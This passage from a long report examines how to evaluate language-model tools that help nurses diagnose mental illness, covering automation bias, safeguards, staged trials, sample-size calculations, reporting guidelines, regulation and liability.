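A nurse who relies on a model for years may become worse at diagnosis without it. This matters where the internet often fails, as it sometimes did even at Penda's urban clinics. But hardly anyone has measured the effect. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports that warnings about weakened reasoning in trainees come largely from opinion pieces and surveys. Obong'o and colleagues didn't study dependence, and found little research on what happens to care when a clinic loses such a tool.

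The Kenyan evidence suggests, if anything, that clinicians learn from the tool. Citizen Digital's *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* reports that clinicians with AI Consult triggered fewer red alerts for unsafe treatment plans over time. The share fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, with no such trend in the comparison group. The clinicians may have learned to avoid the mistakes, or only to write notes that didn't trigger alerts. To find out, researchers could switch the tool off for a month and have experts observe consultations.

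Most nurses in rural health centres have little psychiatric skill to lose, so the bigger risk is that they never acquire it. If the software always supplies the question about mania, a nurse may ask it for years without learning why. A one-line explanation beside the question might help, and several Penda clinicians said they valued learning from AI Consult.

### Which safeguards work?

There is only weak evidence that asking nurses to record a diagnosis before seeing the model's is an effective safeguard. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* compared people who made a judgement before seeing an AI's assessment with people who saw the assessment first. Of those who judged first, 21% followed the AI in at least one of three cases where it was wrong, compared with 24% of those who saw its assessment first. This difference could easily be due to chance.

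In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology also answered written questions on their own first, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change theirs. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones, so answering first did not prevent every such mistake. Recording a first answer is still worthwhile, because a supervisor can then see which diagnoses changed after the model's advice.

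Showing the model's evidence can make health workers more likely to accept a wrong answer. In the same study, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong in 48 decisions. When the physician thought none of the sources supported the model's answer, she kept her own in 23 of 25 cases. When she thought at least one did, she kept her own in only 8 of 23. The sources weren't randomly assigned, and questions with misleading sources may have been harder anyway. But in the antidepressant experiment, where the explanations varied at random, scores were lowest (0.26) when a bad recommendation came with a list of the patient features behind it.

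A list of what is missing or doesn't fit should work differently. A nurse who reads "Past mania: not asked" can ask the question without having to judge the model's reasoning. PsyCIDRA's reports already list such gaps. This seems the most promising safeguard for workers with little training, but no experiment seems to have tested whether it reduces their errors.

There is better evidence that warnings about uncertainty help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which had errors planted in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three other models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of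 1.4 to 13.9.

That is a useful gain, but the test probably favoured the traffic light. Researchers had planted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make them too. Models often make the same mistakes on their own, and then the light could be green when the advice is wrong. A light based on the model's own confidence would have a similar weakness, since models often diagnose confidently from inadequate notes.

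Specialist review can find errors that users miss, as the Kenyan doctors' review did, but a small sample will probably miss rare ones. If 2% of a model's advice is dangerous, a psychiatrist who checks 20 random cases a month has a 33% chance of seeing at least one example. With 100 cases, the chance is 87%. A psychiatrist with little time could concentrate on cases where the nurse and the model disagreed, or where the nurse changed her diagnosis. The psychiatrist should also check some patients whom the model didn't flag, since otherwise nobody will find the omissions. Someone would need to interview a few of these patients again, because the notes won't include symptoms that nobody asked about.

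Practice with planted errors is promising but largely untested. The Pakistani physicians' 20 hours of training covered critical evaluation, but they were still vulnerable to the model's errors. Hands-on practice may work better. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a tool that reduced ASHAs' over-reliance on an AI system by letting them test their expectations of it against what it did. The mammogram study suggests avoiding training that uses only examples where the AI is right.

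Good practice cases would contain errors that models actually make, such as a summary that records "denies past mania" when the transcript contains no such question. They would also include correct advice, because nurses who saw only errors might learn to reject everything. A district could repeat the exercise every few months and record how many errors each nurse catches. If nurses catch only two in ten, the district can't rely on their review as its main protection against the model's mistakes.

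## What evidence should be required before clinical use?

Health workers miss many of a model's mistakes, so before clinics rely on a model, a health ministry needs to know how often it makes them and what happens to patients when it does. No single study can answer both questions. Tests on written cases are quick and can't hurt anyone, but they don't involve patients. A trial in clinics takes years and exposes patients to the model's errors. It makes sense to run the quick, safe tests first and go further only if the results are good enough.

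| Stage | Rough time | What it can show | What it can't show | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on local cases | Weeks | Whether the model recognises illness in local patients' words and records | Whether ordinary notes contain enough to work with | It does worse than a printed questionnaire, or misses emergencies |
| Silent use beside normal care | 3 to 4 months | How accurate it is with ordinary patients | What nurses do with its advice | It is no better than the questionnaire, or much worse in one language |
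| Tests of health workers | 1 to 2 months | Whether they use good advice and reject bad advice | Whether patients recover | Bad advice costs more correct diagnoses than good advice adds |
| Cluster-randomised trial | 2 years | Whether patients do better | Rare harms, and the effects of later versions | Patients do no better than with the questionnaire, or more of them come to harm |
| Monitoring after release | As long as clinics use it | Rare harms and falling accuracy | How patients would have fared without it | Accuracy falls, or the model contributes to a preventable death |

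Researchers should choose the stopping results before each stage begins, because after months of work almost any result can look good enough to continue.

### Tests on local cases

A useful set of test cases represents the people who come to the district's clinics. It includes patients' own words in their own languages, people with no mental disorder, unclear cases where the model should ask another question, and emergencies such as delirium. Developers shouldn't tune the model on the cases that will decide whether it passes. Menon and colleagues, for example, planned to use the first 10 to 20 transcripts from their Rwandan study to adjust GPT-4's instructions, and to leave those transcripts out of the main analysis.

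A small test can give a misleading estimate of a model's accuracy. Suppose 100 people in the test set have depression and the model recognises 85 of them. Its observed sensitivity is 85%, but another 100 people would give a somewhat different figure. The 95% interval, the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 77% to 91%. The PHQ-9's average sensitivity in African clinics is 72%, which is below that range, so the model would look better. If the model had recognised 42 of 50 people instead, the interval would run from 71% to 92%. That range includes 72%, so the two might be equally good. The fairest comparison tests both on the same people and also counts false alarms.

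Testing whether the model recognises emergencies takes far more cases. A model that misses 1% of emergencies would still recognise 300 in a row about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score on 300 can't rule out a failure rate near 1%. In a country whose clinics see 5,000 such emergencies a year, that could mean 50 missed. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, the model would have to recognise about 3,000 in a row. No district has that many on record, so researchers would have to write most of them, and written emergencies are probably easier to recognise than real ones.

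### Silent use beside normal care

In silent use, the nurse assesses patients as usual while the model analyses the nurse's notes, and nobody at the clinic sees its answer. Later that day, a trained interviewer who has seen neither the notes nor the answer gives the patient a structured interview. Comparing the interview with the model's answer shows how well the model performs when notes are hurried or illness is mild. The interview can also reveal facts that the nurse never asked about.

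The Rwandan study follows a similar plan, but its reference standard is weaker because the doctors work from transcripts. They judge each referral decision again after learning how the patient was after five or 14 days. This can reveal mistakes that were not apparent from the transcript, such as an untreated infection, but probably not most psychiatric errors.

If 10% of patients have depression, researchers need to interview about 1,000 to find 100 cases. They can reduce the number of interviews by seeing everyone the nurse, the questionnaire or the model flags, plus a random quarter of the rest. Suppose 700 people are unflagged, and researchers interview 175 of them and find three with depression. The best estimate is that all three methods missed 12 people, but the true number could be anywhere from about 3 to 35. Skipping these interviews would be worse, because every method would then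 look more sensitive than it is.

If the model flags a patient as suicidal during a silent study, in which the clinic's staff don't see its output, someone still has to read the warning that day. The study could send such warnings to a clinician outside the clinic, who would call the nurse if necessary.

A model that interviews patients can't run in the background during an ordinary consultation, because the patient has to talk to it. Researchers would need to arrange separate sessions, after the nurse has finished the consultation, with people who agree to take part.

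### Tests with correct and incorrect advice

At this stage, nurses diagnose realistic cases with correct advice, wrong advice or no advice. Cases without advice, which the trial in Pakistan did not include, are needed to show whether a flawed model is better than no model.

Suppose nurses diagnose 40% of cases correctly by themselves, 60% with correct advice and 10% with wrong advice. Correct advice then adds 20 percentage points and wrong advice takes away 30, so the model would have to be right more than 60% of the time to improve the nurses' accuracy (at 60%, the gains and losses cancel, since 0.6 × 20 = 0.4 × 30). If it were right 70% of the time in silent use, the expected gain would be only five percentage points, which might not justify the cost.

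An average like this gives emergencies no extra weight, so they need a separate rule. For example, the project could stop if nurses given wrong advice send home more emergency patients than nurses given no advice.

If the results are good, two or three clinics could use the model with real patients for a few weeks while an experienced clinician reviews every case by phone the same day. Developers can still fix problems at this point, such as slow internet or warnings that nurses don't understand. They should then leave the software unchanged for the trial.

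### An example trial

Suppose a group of districts wants to test a model that checks nurses' notes for depression and psychosis. Each health centre has one nurse who assesses mental illness, and researchers randomly assign the centres to three groups:

- Existing care, with mhGAP training and whatever supervision the district already provides.
- Existing care plus the PHQ-9 and a few fixed questions about psychosis, which a nurse or assistant reads aloud.
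- Existing care plus the model.

All three groups need the same training and supply of medicines. Otherwise the trial might only show that clinics with medicines do better. Assigning each centre as a whole to one group also keeps clinicians from sharing the model's advice with colleagues in other groups. Agweyu and colleagues couldn't fully prevent this in Kenya because they randomised clinical officers who worked side by side.

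After adult patients see the nurse, research interviewers give them a short structured interview. The trial then follows everyone the interviewers find to have depression or psychosis, whether or not the nurse noticed. If it followed only the patients nurses diagnosed, the model's group might include more people with mild illness who would have recovered anyway, and the model would look better than it was.

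| Outcome | How researchers measure it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery from depression (the main outcome) | Structured interview by someone who doesn't know the patient's group | 6 months |
| Symptoms and functioning | A symptom scale, and questions about work, housework, self-care and relationships | 1, 6 and 12 months |
| Treatment for psychosis | Clinic and hospital registers | 4 weeks |
| Missed emergencies | The nurse's decision, compared with a separate check before the patient leaves | Same day |
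| Wrong prescriptions | A psychiatrist compares new prescriptions with the research interview | 1 and 6 months |
| Referrals completed | Referral slips matched with the hospital's register | 4 weeks |

Wrong prescriptions would include an antidepressant alone for someone with past mania, an antipsychotic for delirium, and any psychiatric drug for someone who has no disorder that requires one. To count prescriptions of the last kind, researchers also have to follow some people without a disorder, perhaps 300 in each group.

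The interviewers will meet people in danger whom the nurse has sent home. They have to report the danger at once, so they should record the nurse's decision first. The research team should help people with psychosis who are still untreated after four weeks. An ethics committee might also want nurses to be told about every case of severe depression. That would be reasonable, but it would make the three groups more alike and any benefit of the model harder to detect.

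Unlike the Kenyan trial, this one should also include people too ill to consent, because a wrong answer could harm them most. A relative would have to agree, and the ethics committee would have to approve.

### How many patients the trial needs

Suppose 30% of people with depression recover within six months under existing care, and the districts would consider 40% a worthwhile improvement. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

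people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.10² ≈ 353

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive result to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real ten-point difference.

The formula assumes that patients are independent of one another, but one nurse's patients tend to have similar outcomes because they share her skills and her clinic's supplies. The within-clinician correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if her patients are no more alike than anyone else's and 1 if they all have the same outcome. The required sample grows by a factor called the design effect:

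design effect = 1 + (patients per nurse − 1) × correlation

With 51 patients per nurse and a correlation of 0.02 between patients of the same nurse, the design effect is 1 + 50 × 0.02 = 2. This doubles the required sample to 706 people per group, or 14 nurses with 51 patients each. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per officer, which implies a correlation of only about 0.006. The correlation would probably be higher in psychiatry, because nurses differ so much in their interest and training.

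Using more nurses with fewer patients each would reduce the total number of patients needed. With 26 patients per nurse, the design effect falls to 1.5, so 21 nurses with 546 patients in total would give about the same statistical precision as 14 nurses with 714. But each extra health centre needs its own interviewer and equipment.

If a fifth of participants drop out, each of the 14 nurses' centres has to enrol 64 people with depression, for a total of 2,688 across the three groups. At 10% prevalence, interviewers would have to see about 27,000 patients to find them, or roughly five a day in each centre for six months. The trial would be large and expensive, but fewer than 10,000 of those patients would attend centres with the model.

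Even then, it could miss a useful effect. If treatment raises the chance of recovery from 30% to 50%, the model can raise the recovery rate by ten percentage points only if it gets treatment to half of the depressed people who would otherwise go without. The difference between the model and the questionnaire would probably be smaller, and detecting a five-point difference takes about four times as many people as detecting a ten-point one.

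Differences between groups would be harder to detect for psychosis. If 1% of the 27,000 patients have it, each group would include about 90 patients with psychosis, enough to detect only a difference of 20 to 25 percentage points in the share who start treatment. Community health workers could increase that number by bringing in people whose families are already worried about them.

If one patient in 200 has an emergency, each group would include about 45 emergencies. A model that missed none of them could still have a true miss rate of 6%. The trial can therefore show that a model is very dangerous in emergencies, but not that it is safe.

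An independent safety board should monitor the results during the trial. The Kenyan trial's board held an early review after the first 1,000 participants, received reports of serious events within 48 hours of the investigators learning of them, and could recommend suspending the trial. The psychiatric trial might add a rule that recruitment pauses if two nurses send an emergency patient home after the model raises no concern.

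### What researchers have to report

Researchers have agreed on several checklists for reporting such studies, each suited to a different stage. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers accuracy tests and adds 18 new or modified items to an older checklist. Researchers who follow it report how ill the patients were, what other conditions the people without the disorder had, whether the assessors knew the model's answer, and whether the participants resemble the people the tool is for. With these details, a ministry could see whether a model had been tested only on clear hospital cases.

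*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items with 50 subitems for studies of language models in general. Under the guideline, researchers should report the model's name, version and last training date, the exact instructions and settings, and how closely the human assessors agreed. If only the model's owner can run it, they should also report when they used it. Without these details, nobody can tell whether a clinic would get the model that researchers tested.

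DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers small-scale use with real patients and includes health workers as study participants. Researchers who follow it describe the health workers' experience and training, how often and why they disagreed with the software, how their performance changed with practice, and any changes developers made to the software during the study.

Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) set out CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. Its 14 additional items include reporting how the software handled poor or missing information and how its output affected decisions. Researchers must also analyse the software's errors or explain why they didn't.

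These checklists make weak studies easier to recognise but don't improve them. A team could follow STARD-AI fully and still have tested its model on only 20 university students. Teams also leave gaps in their reporting. One research team's copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has blank rows for the planned sample size, error and fairness analyses, harms and funding. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI* reviewed 65 trials and found that they typically reported 90% of what they should. But they often left out the version of the algorithm, a serious omission for software that changes every few months.

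### When the model changes

A two-year trial of a language model will usually report on a version that its supplier has already replaced. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a benchmark for one point in time. Repeating the trial for every update would leave clinics permanently with old models, but accepting every update untested would make the trial almost irrelevant. A reasonable compromise is to scale new testing to the size of the change.

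| Change | Minimum new testing |
|---|---|
| Layout or tone of the advice | A short test of nurses with some wrong advice |
| New instructions or a new threshold | All the local cases again |
| New version of the model | All the local cases, several times, then a few weeks of silent use |
| New language, disorder or type of patient | New local cases and a full period of silent use |
| New role, such as interviewing patients instead of checking notes | Every stage, including a trial |

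Even a change of tone needs testing, because the health workers in Rajasthan followed wrong advice far more often when it was presented as a story about a colleague.

An average score is a poor guide to whether an update is safe. Suppose a new version corrects 40 of the old version's mistakes on 500 local cases and makes 15 new ones. It is more accurate overall, but someone must still review the 15 new mistakes. If three of them are missed emergencies that the old version recognised, the district should keep the old version until the developers have fixed the problem.

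All of this depends on knowing when the software has changed. Liu and colleagues warn that even small software changes can seriously affect safety, and say that developers should document each one by version. A clinic's contract should therefore lock the version, forbid unannounced updates, and require several months' notice before the supplier withdraws that version.

Clinics also need a way to detect a decline in the model's performance that nobody has told them about. Suppose researchers identify 50 people with depression every three months through separate interviews and count how many the model missed. If its sensitivity is still 85%, it should miss seven or eight. If 13 or more misses triggered an alarm, about 3% of checks would raise a false alarm, and about 78% would detect a fall to 70% sensitivity. At 10% prevalence, finding 50 people with depression takes 500 interviews every three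 months, which is too many for one district but feasible for a national programme.

### What regulators required in late 2026

The main global guidance is WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), which covers models that handle images and sound as well as text. It gives governments the main responsibility for setting standards. It recommends that a regulator assess and approve models for health care, as resources permit, and that independent auditors check any model in large-scale use. In July 2026 WHO added *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), which recommends how ethics committees should oversee studies.

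Countries don't have to follow any of this. According to a report cited in Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines*, governments need to turn voluntary frameworks into national rules they can enforce.

Rich countries' rules differ considerably. In the United States, software that advises health professionals can fall outside medical device law if they can review the basis for its advice and don't rely mainly on it. This exemption doesn't cover software that gives a diagnosis directly to patients. It makes more sense for a psychiatrist than for a nurse who has never learned why past mania matters to a diagnosis. In the European Union, software that informs diagnostic decisions generally counts as a medical device of at least medium risk, and an independent body must assess it before it is sold.

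Britain is still working out how to judge these tools. On 23 November 2026, its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), announced a regulatory sandbox where developers and regulators can try out evaluation methods under supervision (MHRA, *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*, 2026). Across WHO's European Region, nearly two thirds of countries use AI diagnostics, but only one in 12 has a strategy for governing them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *WHO warns Europe's AI health governance gap is becoming irreversible*.

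Kenya's device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so a clinic might not need the board's approval to use it. The trial still needed approval from an ethics committee, two counties and the national research commission.

India has treated diagnostic software as a medical device since 2020, and its regulator published draft guidance on such software in October 2025. Under the country's telemedicine guidelines, AI may support a doctor but may not itself counsel patients or prescribe. These guidelines are written for settings where a doctor is there to make the decision, but the places that most need help often don't have one.

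A ministry with few experts could save time on checking data security and software quality by relying on another country's approval. But approval for use by American or European doctors is weak evidence of how the same tool will perform when nurses use it in another language, among patients who are mostly well.

### Who is liable?

Suppose the model does not flag the man with a fever who hears his neighbours plotting, and the nurse sends him home and he dies of meningitis. His family could blame the nurse for not taking his temperature, the clinic for giving her forty patients and no thermometer, or the supplier for the model's advice. To win compensation, they would usually have to show that someone was at fault and that the fault caused his death.

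In a November policy brief on Europe, WHO (2026) warns that the complexity of AI can make both very hard for patients to prove. It adds that uncertainty about who is responsible can leave gaps between manufacturers, professionals and organisations. A European Union directive due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026 should help. It treats software as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without being negligent. It also lets courts sometimes presume a defect when the technology makes one too hard to prove.

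In Kenya and India, responsibility falls mainly on the clinician. Clinicians in the Kenyan trial kept full responsibility for managing their patients, though this was a trial rule, not a court's decision. The Indian guidelines leave the final advice and prescription to the doctor.

Making nurses solely liable is simple and gives them a reason to stay alert, but it would punish them for mistakes they had little chance of catching. Fear of blame could also lead them to follow the model against their own judgement, or to refer every patient rather than rely on it.

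A fairer contract would make the supplier responsible for defects and unannounced updates, the ministry for staffing and choosing the tool, and the nurse for serious carelessness. The ministry could also run a compensation fund that pays injured patients without requiring them to prove fault. Few families in a poor district could afford to sue a foreign software company, so a fund would probably help them more than a right to go to court. For any of this to work, the clinic has to keep a secure record of the model's advice and the version that gave it.

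### Protection or prolonged neglect?

People who want faster adoption argue that delay also harms patients. If a model raised the recovery rate by ten percentage points, and 10,000 people with depression visited a region's clinics each year, each year of delay for testing would mean about 1,000 fewer recoveries. Existing care misses most depression and has never had to meet such a standard. Expensive trials also favour large companies and widely spoken languages, so nobody may build a tool for Khasi.

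Supporters of strict rules reply that the 1,000 recoveries exist only if the model works, which is what the trial is meant to find out. AI Consult clearly improved clinicians' notes, but its benefit to patients remained uncertain. A harmful tool can also be hard to remove once a ministry has paid for it and cut other services. According to UNRIC's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance*, a report by WHO's European office on discussions among experts from 105 countries similarly concludes that progress should be judged by how ready countries are to govern AI rather than how fast they deploy it. El Plural's *La inteligencia artificial puede escucharte, pero no es tu psicóloga* (2026) reports a further WHO warning that AI could widen access to psychological care while leaving out the people who most need support.

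Much of the disagreement is about how likely an untested model is to do harm and how long clinics would keep using it. Suppose a model is equally likely to raise recovery by ten points or lower it by five, and nobody would find out which without a trial. The expected results for the region with 10,000 patients a year are as follows.

| Years until something better replaces the model | Extra recoveries if every clinic starts now | Extra recoveries after a two-year trial, with adoption only if it works |
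|---|---|---|
| 3 | 750 | 500 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 1,500 |

Testing first is better over five years but worse over three. Critics of long trials therefore have a good point about technology that changes quickly, provided the likely harm is small and the likely benefit is large. If there were instead an even chance of a ten-point loss, starting now would have no expected benefit.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the stages before the trial could take as little as six months. A ministry could then introduce the model in a few randomly chosen districts at a time and compare them with the districts still waiting. Any benefit would reach patients sooner, and the ministry would still learn whether the model works. This approach would suit a tool that reminds nurses to ask about mania or take a temperature, since the nurse still does her own assessment.

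A ministry should wait for a completed trial before using a model that decides which patients see the nurse. The rules on emergencies should be equally strict whether or not a tool makes that decision, since a shortage of psychiatrists doesn't make it any safer to send someone with meningitis home.
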